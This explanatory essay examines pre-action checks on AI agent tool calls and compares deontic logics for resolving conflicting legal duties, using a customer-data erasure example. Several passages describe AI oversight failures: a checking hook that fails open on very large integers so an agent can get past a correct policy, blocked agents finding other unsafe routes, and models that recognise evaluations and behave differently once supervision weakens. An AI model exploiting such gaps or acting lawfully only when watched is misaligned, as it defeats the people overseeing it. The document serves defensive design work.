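# Checking AI Agents' Planned Actions Against Overlapping and Conflicting Rules

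## What a check before action must decide

An AI agent is a computer system, usually with a language model at its core, that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. It may look up an order, send a payment or cancel a booking. Laws, contracts, court orders and company policies govern many of these actions, and some of the actions are impossible to undo. A pre-action check is a separate test, run before the agent acts, of whether a proposed action complies with the applicable rules. Some checks only compare a number with a limit. Others have to handle several bodies of rules from authorities that never coordinated with each other, and a verdict of "allowed" from such a check may not mean that the action complies with all of them.

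### Between proposal and execution

A language model produces only text, so it cannot delete a record by itself. The software around it supplies the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments, such as `delete_record` and a customer number. The software runs the function and passes the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and a schema for its parameters. The model chooses which tool to call, but the specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse the call.

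A check can run at any point between the model's reply and the function's execution. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) describes four common places: a wrapper inside the agent's own program, a gateway in front of the tool server, a proxy on the network path, and a hook that a coding agent triggers before each call. All four query a policy decision point, a service that evaluates the rules and returns a verdict, but the information available differs between them. The wrapper has access to every argument but not the network destination, while the proxy has access to the destination and the request body but not the tool's definition.

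Shaw sent the same test cases through all four places in a system that Shaw also built. For every case a place could carry, its verdict matched the wrapper's, with one exception. The hook never consulted the decision point when an argument contained an integer of $2^{53}$ or more. The system could be set to fail closed, which means refusing a call when it has no usable verdict, but by default it failed open and let the call proceed. An agent could therefore get past a correct policy by including an integer that large in an argument.

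AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advises against relying on rules in the agent's instructions, because hostile text can manipulate a prompt. It recommends an external, deterministic check that runs before the tool does. Ordinary access control is not enough either, because it only determines who may access data, such as a customer's file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the control on the action, so an agent with lawful access to data can still be refused permission to send a message or move funds.

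### A record to delete

Suppose a company sells to customers in the European Union and is also defending a lawsuit in the United States. A customer asks it to erase all their data. The company's support agent finds the record and plans to call `delete_record`, which wipes the profile, the messages and the invoices in one go. Four sets of rules bear on that call:

- Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure.
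- The tax law of the EU country where the company has its seat requires it to keep invoices for some years.
- A US court has ordered the company to preserve records that may matter to the lawsuit.
- Company policy requires an identity check before any deletion.

Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) places the duty to erase on the "controller", in this case the company. A request triggers that duty only if one of six grounds also applies. The data may no longer be necessary for the purpose for which the company collected them, or the customer may have withdrawn consent where no other legal ground for processing exists. The other grounds are a successful objection to the processing, unlawful processing, a legal duty to erase under EU or member-state law, and data collected in offering online services to children. Where a ground applies,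 the company must erase the data "without undue delay". *Right to erasure and right to restriction of processing*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives one month as the outer limit for a response.

Article 17(3) then removes the right and the duty "to the extent that processing is necessary" for any of five purposes. Point (b) covers compliance with a legal obligation under "Union or Member State law", which includes the tax rule on invoices but not the American order, since that rests on US law. Point (e) covers the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", which may protect some of the evidence in the lawsuit. A lawyer would have to decide whether it protects everything the US court ordered kept, and the answer could differ from one message to the next.

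### The five steps

Every check has to find the rules that apply, put them in a form it can process, establish the facts, reach a verdict and act on it.

Mistakes in finding the rules are the hardest to notice afterwards. A checker that has only Article 17 and the company policy will approve the deletion, and its output will look like that of a checker that had every relevant rule. In the example, the court order is the most likely to be missed, because it is in a lawyer's files rather than in a collection of statutes.

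A rule can be represented as a logical formula, a program, or plain English that a language model reads. Translation into logic is fragile, and a well-formed formula can still express a different rule from the one the rule's author intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified translation as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language-model translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language were semantically correct.

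The facts in the example include whether the customer has passed the identity check, which invoices fall within the retention period, and which messages the court order covers. An agent's statement that it has verified the customer is poor evidence, since the agent may have misread something or followed an instruction that an attacker planted in an email. For this reason, the checker described in *LEANGUARD* (2026), which is built on the proof language Lean, uses a trusted component to read the relevant facts from the actual state of the system.

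The same checker gives a clear picture of how a verdict can follow from rules and facts. Let $c$ be the proposed call together with those facts and the history so far. Among the rules that apply to $c$, let $p$ range over permissions, $r$ over requirements and $f$ over prohibitions. Then

$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

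The formula allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, it meets every requirement, it matches no prohibition, and the evaluation runs without error. A single matching prohibition therefore blocks a call even if a permission covers it. Requiring a permission reverses the usual legal presumption that private parties may do whatever no rule forbids. *LEANGUARD* includes a proof that an "allow" from the checker satisfies this formula. The proof protects people only if the facts are true and every consequential call passes through the monitor, and even then the protection extends only to the rules as written.

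In the example, the identity check is a requirement and the tax rule and court order are prohibitions, so `delete_record` fails. But the duty to erase doesn't fit naturally into the formula, which applies only to calls an agent has proposed. A company can breach that duty by doing nothing. Blocking the deletion complies with the tax rule and the court order, but the one-month deadline on the customer's request keeps approaching, and a check that tests only proposed calls won't detect that the company has missed it.

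Several designs add a third outcome besides allowing or denying an action. In *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), the service can require a human's approval first, which seems the sensible result for the customer's record. An agent that is simply refused usually tries something else, which may be no better. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a single study of agents handling transactions in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low.

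### Duties, exceptions and conflicts

An obligation requires an act, and a prohibition forbids one. Either can be rewritten as the other, since a prohibition on deleting invoices is the same as an obligation not to delete them. A permission leaves someone free to act. It can be the absence of a prohibition or an explicit grant like the one the formula above requires, and a checker's designer has to choose which counts.

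All of these apply to somebody. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) points out that current law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so it is unclear how an agent could break a law. The example avoids this problem because every duty in it falls on the company, so the check only has to determine whether the call would put the company in breach.

An exception is a condition under which a rule that would otherwise apply does not, as with the five purposes in Article 17(3). Rules overlap when more than one of them applies to the same act. Overlap is common and mostly harmless. For example, the company can obey both its identity policy and Article 17 by checking identity before deleting. Rules conflict only when nobody could obey all the ones that apply. If one rule permits an act and another forbids it, the two are inconsistent as written, but refraining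 from the act satisfies both.

The two laws do not conflict over the invoices. The exception in Article 17(3)(b) lifts the duty to erase them, so the company can keep the invoices and erase what no other rule protects. The agent cannot do this because its tool deletes everything or nothing. With a more selective tool, it could comply with both laws, and a good check would help it see that. The court order can create a real conflict. If it covers messages that Article 17 obliges the company to erase, and point (e) does not exempt them, the company will break one rule whether it deletes or keeps them, even with a better tool.

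### Three tie-breakers and their limits

Lawyers traditionally use three maxims to choose between conflicting rules. A higher rule prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), so a statute beats a company policy. A specific rule prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*). A later rule prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*). Each maxim gives a checker a priority relation, an ordering that determines which rule wins.

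The legal maxims for resolving conflicts between rules can give different answers. For example, a country might have a 2012 statute requiring clinics to keep patient files for ten years and a 2024 statute requiring every business to erase personal data when a customer asks. If a patient asks a clinic to erase a file from last year, *lex posterior* favours erasing it because the 2024 statute is later, while *lex specialis* favours keeping it because the 2012 statute is more specific. *Lex superior*, which favours the higher-ranking law, doesn't help because both are ordinary statutes. Many lawyers would favour the 2012 statute, presuming that a legislature passing a general law does not normally mean to override special regimes. But a sentence in the preamble of the 2024 statute could overturn that presumption. A programmer who hard-codes a preference for specific rules over later ones has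 therefore taken a position on a legal question, perhaps without noticing.

Specificity is also hard to apply on its own when two rules only partly overlap. It is easy to see that a rule about clinics is more specific than a rule about businesses, because every clinic is a business. But a rule about minors and a rule about invoices share only the cases that involve both, so neither is more specific.

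A deeper problem with the customer's record is that all three maxims assume a single legal order. An EU regulation and a US court order have no common higher authority, and asking which came later makes little sense. Within one company's software, the designers can decide which rules take priority. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, combines built-in safety checks, restrictions for the current run, user rules and defaults, and is designed to keep a broad "allow" from overriding a task-specific restriction. This works because one party controls all the layers.

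### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as "no refunds above $80", which fix their content in advance, from standards, such as "take reasonable care", which leave it to whoever applies them. Many provisions mix the two by using open-textured terms, which clearly cover some cases but leave others uncertain. Article 17 has several, including "undue delay", "necessary" and "overriding legitimate grounds". A program can compare two dates, but someone has to decide whether the company still needs a three-year-old complaint for the purpose it was stored for.

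A company can convert a standard into a rule, such as by telling its agents to erase within 14 days. This makes checking simple and predictable, but the rule will be wrong in some of the cases the standard would have handled. Enforcement may also become too strict. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, and that automatic compliance can give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply so aggressively.

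It is not obvious what makes an answer to an open-textured question correct. *Law-Following AI* (2025) discusses one option, which is to have the agent predict what a court would decide. This ties the verdict to a recognised authority, but some legal questions are unlikely to reach a court, and the prediction must leave out improper influences such as the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence.

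### Kinds of checker and kinds of error

A symbolic checker applies explicit rules by logic or ordinary code, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. This makes it easy to test and audit, but "determinism is not the same as correctness" (*ToolGuardian*, 2026), and a checker with a wrong rule will keep repeating the same error. A learned checker uses a trained model, usually a language model, to judge the action, as with the plain-English policies in Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*. It can apply a vague term such as "undue delay" without a formula, but it can also misread a rule or be swayed by a persuasive message. Hybrid checkers combine the two methods. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a language model judges whether the agent has met the policy's prerequisites, using facts that tools have confirmed, and the surrounding software blocks any call that changes data until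 the model authorises it.

Any check before action can make two errors: a wrongful allow, which passes an act that breaks a rule, and a wrongful block, which stops an act that breaks none. A wrongful block is often safe for a payment that can wait until tomorrow, but when the act is deleting the customer's record, both errors can do legal damage. A wrongful allow destroys invoices or evidence that nobody can recover. A wrongful block, if it lasts, leaves the company holding data that it had a duty to erase.

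### Building obedience into the agent

A more ambitious idea is to make the agent itself law-abiding. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers should design agents used in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for tell them to. The law would impose duties directly on these agents without granting them rights. The agents would not have to obey every law perfectly, and they could still take some legal risks.

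Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the legal side is workable but objects that nobody has a robust method for guaranteeing in advance that an advanced model will keep complying. In experiments, models have recognised that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass, so an agent might appear lawful in every test and act otherwise once supervision weakens. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default and that current training gives no strong guarantee that they will. They propose making high-stakes deployment conditional on evidence that the agent is law-following, but this seems insufficient by itself if the model can recognise a test. Hernandez Delgado would add monitoring after deployment and limits on what the agent can do. A pre-action check is a control of this sort. It can stop an unlawful call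 regardless of the agent's disposition, as long as the agent cannot bypass the check and does not supply the facts it relies on.

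## Writing obligations and exceptions in logic

Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. A symbolic checker needs some form of it because a company can have a duty to keep an invoice that it has already erased, and ordinary propositional logic has no operator for what ought to be true. Deontic systems mostly agree on simple cases, but they differ over what follows when someone has broken a duty or when two duties conflict. Both questions arise for the customer's record.

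### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds an operator $O$ to propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The formula $O\varphi$ reads "it is obligatory that $\varphi$". An act is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, set the system out as propositional logic with one extra rule, which makes every theorem obligatory, and two axioms:

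$$\text{K:}\quad O(\varphi \to \psi) \to (O\varphi \to O\psi)$$

$$\text{D:}\quad O\varphi \to \neg O\neg\varphi$$

Under axiom K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, its consequent is obligatory too. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, so if an act is obligatory, refraining from it is not. On the usual interpretation, $O\varphi$ ("$\varphi$ is obligatory") is true if $\varphi$ holds in every ideal world, and D guarantees that at least one ideal world exists.

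In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that the system cannot handle. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, retells it with a neighbour who needs help. You ought to help ($h$). If you help, you ought to tell the neighbour that you are coming ($t$). If you don't help, you ought not to tell them. You don't help. The third statement is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises only from the violation of another one. A natural translation is $Oh$, $O(h \to t)$, $\neg h \to O\neg t$ and $\neg h$, and it leads to trouble in four steps:

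1. By axiom K, $O(h \to t)$ gives $Oh \to Ot$.
2. Since $Oh$ holds, so does $Ot$.
3. Since $\neg h$ holds, $\neg h \to O\neg t$ gives $O\neg t$.
4. By axiom D, $Ot$ gives $\neg O\neg t$, which contradicts step 3.

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker built this way would classify every action as both obligatory and forbidden. Yet the four English sentences are consistent, and none of them follows from the others.

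Writing the two conditionals in the same form removes the contradiction but makes one sentence redundant. If the second sentence becomes $h \to Ot$, it follows from the fact that you don't help, because a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true. If instead the third becomes $O(\neg h \to \neg t)$, it follows from $Oh$ alone. Worse, the first two sentences in this version still yield $Ot$, so someone who stays at home ought to announce a visit. Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, used a theorem prover on a version about theft and punishment. They found that the mixed translation was inconsistent and that each of the two repairs contained a redundant sentence. They preferred the form $h \to Ot$, since the other gives no way to derive an actual duty from a fact.

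Two conflicting duties cause the same breakdown even when nobody has broken a rule. If the company ought to erase an invoice and ought not to erase it, axiom D makes the rules contradictory. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, argue that such a conflict is not a contradiction. Their example is a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, where one rule requires people to leave and another requires them to stay. The situation is logically consistent, but people in it have to break one of the rules. Robaldo and Pozzato also criticise most logics that tolerate conflicts, because these logics treat a conflict like any other consistent set of formulas and give no warning. This second criticism matters more for a pre-action check.

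### Defeasible deontic logic

A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. Defeasible deontic logic builds obligations out of such rules. It remains in use for agents: *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in it. A set of rules in this logic, called a theory, has five ingredients:

- Facts are statements that the checker takes as given, such as that a valid erasure request exists.
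- Strict rules, written $\to$, have conclusions that always follow. They suit definitions, such as that calling `delete_record` counts as erasing the invoice.
- Defeasible rules, written $\Rightarrow_O$ for obligations and $\Rightarrow_P$ for permissions, have conclusions that normally follow.
- Defeaters, written $\leadsto$, can block a conclusion but never establish one.
- A priority relation, written $>$, states which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

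For one invoice in the customer's record, let *Request* mean that the customer has made a request and one of the six grounds in Article 17 applies, and let *Retained* mean that the invoice is still within the tax law's retention period. Then the two duties are

$$r_1:\ \textit{Request} \Rightarrow_O \textit{Erase} \qquad\qquad r_2:\ \textit{Retained} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{Erase}$$

and the priority is $r_2 > r_1$. The authority for that priority is the exception for legal obligations in Article 17(3)(b). Somebody has to read the article and enter the priority, because nothing in the two rules implies it.

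Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, define exactly when an obligation is provable. A rule is applicable if its ordinary premises are among the facts and the logic has already proved any obligations or permissions among its premises. An obligation to do $q$ is then provable if it is itself a fact, or if three conditions hold:

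1. The facts do not include an obligation or permission to do the opposite, or a statement that $q$ is not obligatory.
2. At least one applicable obligation rule supports $q$.
3. Every rule that supports the opposite of $q$ either has a premise that fails or loses to a stronger applicable rule for $q$. If the opposing rule is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule can beat it.

Suppose the facts are *Request* and *Retained*, and we want to prove that the company must not erase the invoice. The facts contain no ready-made obligations or permissions, so the first condition holds. Rule $r_2$ is applicable and supports $\neg\textit{Erase}$, so the second condition holds. The only opposing rule, $r_1$, is also applicable, but $r_2$ is stronger, so the third condition holds. The prohibition is therefore provable. A duty to erase is not provable, because $r_2$ opposes it and no rule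 overrides $r_2$. A gate, the component that lets a call through or blocks it, should therefore block `delete_record`.

Without the priority, both rules are still applicable, but neither is stronger, so each stops the other at the third condition. The logic then proves neither a duty to erase the invoice nor a duty to keep it. Governatori and colleagues call an act weakly permitted if the logic cannot prove a prohibition on it, so erasing and keeping the invoice are both weakly permitted.

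This is dangerous in a gate. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a supervisor that tests an agent's action by checking whether its prohibition is provable. Under the unranked rules, the two strong legal duties cancel out, so the test finds nothing against the deletion, just as if no rule mentioned invoices, and the agent may destroy the record. The formula in *LEANGUARD* would not allow the deletion, because it requires an explicit permission and the theory contains none. The checker could also look for applicable prohibitions that no stronger rule overrides, and report a conflict whenever it finds one. The proof procedure already computes this information but leaves it out of the final verdict.

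Defeaters are useful for exceptions that free someone from a duty without imposing the opposite duty. For example, if the company needs a message to defend a lawsuit, Article 17(3)(e), on legal claims, releases it from the duty to erase the message but does not require the company to keep it. The encoding is $\textit{NeededForClaim} \leadsto \neg\textit{EraseMessage}$. The defeater needs no priority, because an applicable opposing rule blocks a proof unless a stronger rule overrides it.

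For the invoice, a defeater alone is not enough. If the encoder writes Article 17(3)(b) as a separate defeater $d$ and states no priorities, $d$ prevents the proof of a duty to erase, but $r_1$ still prevents the proof of the tax duty. Adding $d > r_1$ makes the tax duty provable, because the rule that beats an opponent does not have to be the rule that supports the conclusion. The exception removes the erasure rule and the tax rule supplies the prohibition, which is arguably closer to how the law works than ranking tax law directly over the GDPR.

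### A record already deleted

Suppose the agent erased the invoice yesterday, and company policy requires staff to restore any wrongly erased invoice from a backup. Defeasible deontic logic can attach this second duty to the first:

$$r_2':\ \textit{Retained} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{Erase} \otimes \textit{Restore}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that if the company breaks the first duty, the second comes into force. Proving *Restore* requires proving that the first duty exists and finding that the company has violated it. With $r_2' > r_1$ and the fact *Erase*, both conditions hold, so the company must restore the invoice. The prohibition on erasing it also remains provable, which together with *Erase* records a violation. Chisholm's puzzle does not produce a contradiction here, because in this logic "it ought to be so" never implies "it is so".

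Without the priority, the logic cannot prove the original duty to keep the invoice, so it cannot prove a violation or derive the repair duty to restore the invoice. The formal condition also counts a duty as violated if the facts do not include a statement that it has been met. A checker that has no information on whether the invoice still exists will therefore derive a duty to restore it. If the invoice is intact, whoever supplies the facts has to state this explicitly.

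The chain also affects who counts as compliant. Governatori and colleagues describe a contract that requires payment within seven days or, failing that, payment with 5 percent interest or, failing that, payment with 10 percent interest. A customer who pays late with 10 percent interest complies with the chain, but to a lower degree. If the encoder writes the three clauses as separate rules, the customer has broken two of them. Either reading may be right for a contract. For a tax law, it seems doubtful that restoring a deleted invoice makes the deletion lawful, so an encoder who uses a chain should not let the gate treat the deletion as lawful.

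van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, show why an exception must not be confused with a violation. In their example, a cottage should have no fence, a cottage next to a cliff should have a white fence, and any fence should be white. Somebody sees a white fence. If there is a cliff, the first rule no longer applies and the owner has done nothing wrong. If there is no cliff, the first rule is still in force and the owner has broken it, even though the fence is the right colour. They adopt the principle that unexpected behaviour is a violation unless a more specific rule overrides the duty, so that criminals have few chances to pass off their behaviour as exceptional. In the company's case, leaving the invoice in place falls under an exception to Article 17 and breaches nothing. Restoring an erased invoice is like painting the fence white.

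### Input/output logic

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic from the view that norms are neither true nor false. A person can obey "keep the invoices" or disobey it, but it makes no sense to ask whether it is true. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, therefore write a norm as a pair $(a, x)$, meaning that in situation $a$, $x$ ought to be the case. Given a set of norms $N$ and a set of facts $A$, the simplest version computes the duties as

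$$out_1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))$$

where $Cn$ collects everything that follows logically from a set. The procedure first works out the consequences of the facts, then looks up the norms whose conditions are among them, and finally works out the consequences of what those norms require. Three stronger versions add reasoning by cases, the reuse of derived duties as inputs for further norms, or both.

Let $q$ stand for the valid request, $i$ for the invoice being within its retention period, and $e$ for its erasure. The norms are $(q, e)$ and $(i, \neg e)$, and the facts are $q$ and $i$. Both norms apply, so the output contains both $e$ and $\neg e$. Every formula follows from that contradiction, so the unconstrained logic fails here just as standard deontic logic does.

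The solution is to constrain the output. The method takes every maximal subset of the norms whose output is consistent with a chosen set of constraints, and computes each subset's output separately. Here there are two such subsets, one with only the erasure norm and one with only the retention norm. The checker can then combine the outputs in two ways. A credulous reading accepts every duty found in at least one output, so both erasing and keeping the invoice are obligatory, which makes the conflict visible. A skeptical reading accepts only what all outputs share, which here is nothing except logical truths. A gate that relied on the skeptical reading would miss the conflict and could let the deletion through for the same reason as before.

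This basic construction has no priority relation. An encoder who wants retention to prevail can build the exception into the erasure norm, as $(q \land \neg i,\, e)$, so that only the retention norm fires. But the checker then needs a positive finding that the retention period is over before it will derive any duty to erase, so the customer's right has no effect if the tax status of a document is unknown.

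Constraints also deal with broken duties if the facts serve as the constraints. In Chisholm's case, you don't help. The method drops the norm that requires helping, because its output contradicts this fact, and keeps the other two. The result is that you ought not to tell the neighbour you are coming, which is the sensible answer. The same method works for an erased invoice if we add a norm $(i \land e,\, s)$ that requires restoring it. If the facts include $e$, the only remaining duty is $s$. As Steen notes, the violated duty may still be in force in principle, but it is no longer in the output.

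Before the agent acts, the deletion is only a proposal. If the programmer enters the proposed call as a fact and asks what duties follow, the constraint removes the prohibition that the call would break, and the output is an instruction to restore the invoice afterwards. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that dropping a duty in this way may be right where the fact is unalterable, but not where it can still change. Since the proposed action can still change, the programmer should compare it with the output and keep it out of the input.

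Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge another weakness, that the result depends on how the encoder divides up the norms. Suppose a single norm forbids erasing the invoices or the messages, and the invoices are already gone. The method drops the whole norm, including its protection for the messages. If the encoder had written two norms, the method would have kept the one for messages. Splitting every norm into its smallest parts fixes this case, but they write that it "looks suspiciously like hacking", and it can make other cases worse. In one of their examples, splitting a norm restores a prohibition that a more specific rule was supposed to replace.

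Even so, the approach has been used to encode legislation. According to Steen, the DAPRECO knowledge base extensively encodes the GDPR in a richer form of input/output logic.

### Prioritized defaults

The philosopher John Horty treats rules as reasons. Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, starts from defaults, rules of the form "if $X$, then normally $Y$", and a ranking of their strength. The question is which set of defaults, called a scenario, a reasoner should act on. A default is binding in a scenario if it passes three tests:

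- It is triggered, meaning that its premise follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
- It is not conflicted, meaning that they do not already imply the opposite of its conclusion.
- It is not defeated, meaning that no stronger triggered default supports the opposite.

A scenario is proper, roughly, if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. (Horty adds a condition to exclude defaults that support only themselves.)

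In the example, the request triggers $\delta_1$, which supports erasing the invoice, and the retention period triggers $\delta_2$, which supports keeping it. $\delta_2$ is stronger. The scenario $\{\delta_1\}$ fails because $\delta_2$ defeats $\delta_1$. The empty scenario fails because it omits $\delta_2$, which is binding in it, and the scenario with both defaults fails because its conclusions contradict each other. Only $\{\delta_2\}$ is proper, so the company should keep the invoice. Without the ranking, $\{\delta_1\}$ and $\{\delta_2\}$ are both proper. Horty discusses three responses: pick one scenario arbitrarily, treat whatever either supports as an obligation, or accept only what both support. An arbitrary choice is plainly unsuitable for an irreversible deletion, though Horty calls it sensible in general.

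Two extensions make this treatment especially suited to law. The first lets one default exclude another from consideration. For example, Article 17(3)(b) could become a default with the retention period as its premise and "disregard $\delta_1$" as its conclusion. The erasure rule then no longer counts as a reason, so nothing opposes $\delta_2$, and the encoder need not rank one statute above the other.

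The second extension allows priorities to be conclusions of defaults. In the clinic example, a 2012 statute requires the clinic to keep patient files, while a 2024 statute requires every business to erase data on request. One default can rank the later statute higher (*lex posterior*), and another can rank the more specific statute higher (*lex specialis*). These two defaults conflict, so a further default has to rank them. If it favours specificity, the clinic keeps the file in the only proper scenario. If nobody supplies it, there are again two proper scenarios. The logic makes the conflict explicit and leaves a lawyer to settle it, which is better than hiding the choice in a program's code. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) brings both fixed and context-dependent priorities of this kind to learning agents.

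### Weak constraints

In answer set programming, the programmer describes what a solution must look like, and a program called a solver finds one by searching for consistent combinations of statements. Each solution is called an answer set. A hard constraint rules out any answer set that violates it, while a weak constraint only adds a penalty with a weight and a level. The solver looks for the answer set with the smallest total penalty at the highest level and uses lower levels to break ties.

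Hatschka and colleagues use this to encode norms. Their programs share a core that considers, for each action, whether it is obligatory, forbidden or neither, and whether the agent does it. Hard constraints exclude answer sets in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to do something obligatory or does something forbidden. Small penalties at level 1 discourage the solver from inventing duties for no reason. In their notation, the two rules for the invoice are:

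```
:~ -O(erase), request.   [1:2]
:~ -F(erase), retained.  [1:3]
```

The first line imposes a penalty of 1 at level 2 if there is a valid request and erasing is not obligatory. The second imposes a penalty of 1 at level 3 if the invoice is within its retention period and erasing is not forbidden. Forbidding the erasure avoids the level 3 penalty, while making it obligatory or leaving it free incurs that penalty, so erasing is forbidden in the best answer set.

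If both rules are at level 2, forbidding the erasure and requiring it each incur a penalty of 1 at that level, and leaving it free incurs 2, so the first two tie as the best answers. A program that requests only one best answer from the solver will get one of them, and it will look like a firm verdict. The checker should request all the best answers and refer the case to a person if their verdicts differ.

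Weights on the same level add up. Hatschka and colleagues intend this for cases where several minor duties together match a major one, so three duties of weight 1 balance one of weight 3. This may be reasonable for competing appointments but is hard to defend for legal duties. Customer requests that conflict with a statutory prohibition should not override it, however many there are. Putting the prohibition on a higher level prevents this, because no number of lower-level penalties can outweigh one on a higher level.

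A repair duty is another weak constraint, which adds a penalty if the agent has erased the invoice and restoring it is not obligatory. Once the erasure is a fact, the core's hard constraints rule out the answer "erasing is forbidden". As with input/output logic, a programmer who enters a proposed deletion as a fact will not see the prohibition among the conclusions. The penalty at level 3 will still indicate a problem, so a checker of this type should examine the penalty as well as the answer. Hatschka and colleagues tested the method by filtering the moves of a program that plays Pac-Man under added ethical rules. The filter performed about as well as an earlier one built on defeasible deontic logic, and they considered its results ethically preferable.

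### Exceptions in Catala

Statutes usually state a general rule before its exceptions, which sometimes come many paragraphs later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that follows this order, so that each paragraph of the law can sit next to the code that implements it. The paper's main example is section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people exclude part of the profit on the sale of their home from taxable income. The general limit is \$250,000, and a later paragraph raises it to \$500,000 for certain married couples. In Catala, one definition sets the limit at \$250,000, and a second, marked as an exception to the first, sets it at \$500,000 under its own condition.

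The duty to erase an invoice fits the same pattern:

```
definition must_erase equals valid_request

exception definition must_erase
  under condition within_retention
  consequence equals false
```

To compute `must_erase`, the program first evaluates the exceptions. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, it uses the general definition. Exceptions can have exceptions, so the definitions form a tree. If two exceptions to the same definition apply and neither is an exception to the other, the program stops with an error. The same happens if the programmer forgets the word `exception`, because two definitions then apply and neither has priority.

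Stopping at a conflict is better than silently permitting the action, provided that the surrounding software refuses a call when the checker crashes. In the system that Shaw tested, such calls went ahead by default. The program can also stop unnecessarily, because in the 2021 version of the language it counts applicable exceptions without comparing their values. If an invoice is subject to the tax law and is also evidence in a lawsuit, an encoder might write two exceptions that both set `must_erase` to false, and the program would stop even though they agree. To avoid this, the encoder has to combine them into one condition.

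Catala calculates values and has no operator for obligation. The code above establishes only that the company need not erase the invoice, and the tax law's prohibition on erasing it requires a separate variable. Catala also has no special treatment of broken duties, although a programmer can define what is owed when a condition holds. It works best for statutes that amount to a calculation, such as taxes and benefits. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while encoding them in Catala.

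*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes another legal language, s(LAW), which returns several answers where the law is ambiguous or gives an official discretion. This would suit a check that can refer doubtful cases to a person.

### Cost and the source of priorities

The five methods that can survive a conflict respond differently when nobody has ranked erasure against retention, and their computing costs differ even more.

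| Method | Verdict without a ranking | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | No duty either way | Grows in proportion to the size of the rules |
| Constrained input/output logic | Both duties or neither, depending on the reading | Exponential in the worst case for known methods |
| Prioritized defaults | Two proper scenarios | Up to $2^n$ scenarios for $n$ defaults |
| Weak constraints | Two equally cheap answers | Up to $4^n$ combinations for $n$ actions |
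| Catala | The program stops with an error | That of an ordinary program |

Governatori and colleagues prove that their method's running time grows linearly with the number of rules and of statements in them. The result holds only for rules without variables, so "keep every invoice for the retention period" has to become a separate rule for each invoice. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, notes that full defeasible logic, which allows variables, is only recursively enumerable, so a program can eventually confirm every conclusion that follows but may run forever on one that doesn't. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a related logic that takes linear time without variables and exponential time in general.

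Constrained input/output logic is harder because the checker has to search for suitable subsets of the norms and test consistency for each one, which is itself a hard problem. Steen's program, *rio*, turns this work into a series of queries to a standard solver. The table's figures for defaults and weak constraints are for an exhaustive search, most of which good solvers avoid. Computing time is unlikely to decide which method to use if a tool call involves only a few dozen rules, but it could for a company that wants to check thousands of calls a minute against an entire regulation.

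The priorities are a bigger problem than the computing time, since the verdict on the invoice depended on them in almost every method. Horty lists specificity, reliability, authority and a person's own reasoning as possible sources of priorities. The logic of van der Torre and Tan derives some priorities by letting more specific duties override general ones, but it treats a direct clash between two equally specific duties as an inconsistency. Merigoux and colleagues first allowed Catala programs to compare priorities while running. They dropped this because it made the language almost impossible to explain, and because every statute they examined already fixed its own order of rules and exceptions. This is good evidence about conflicts within a statute, but it does not help with a US court order, which is not an exception to any paragraph of the GDPR.

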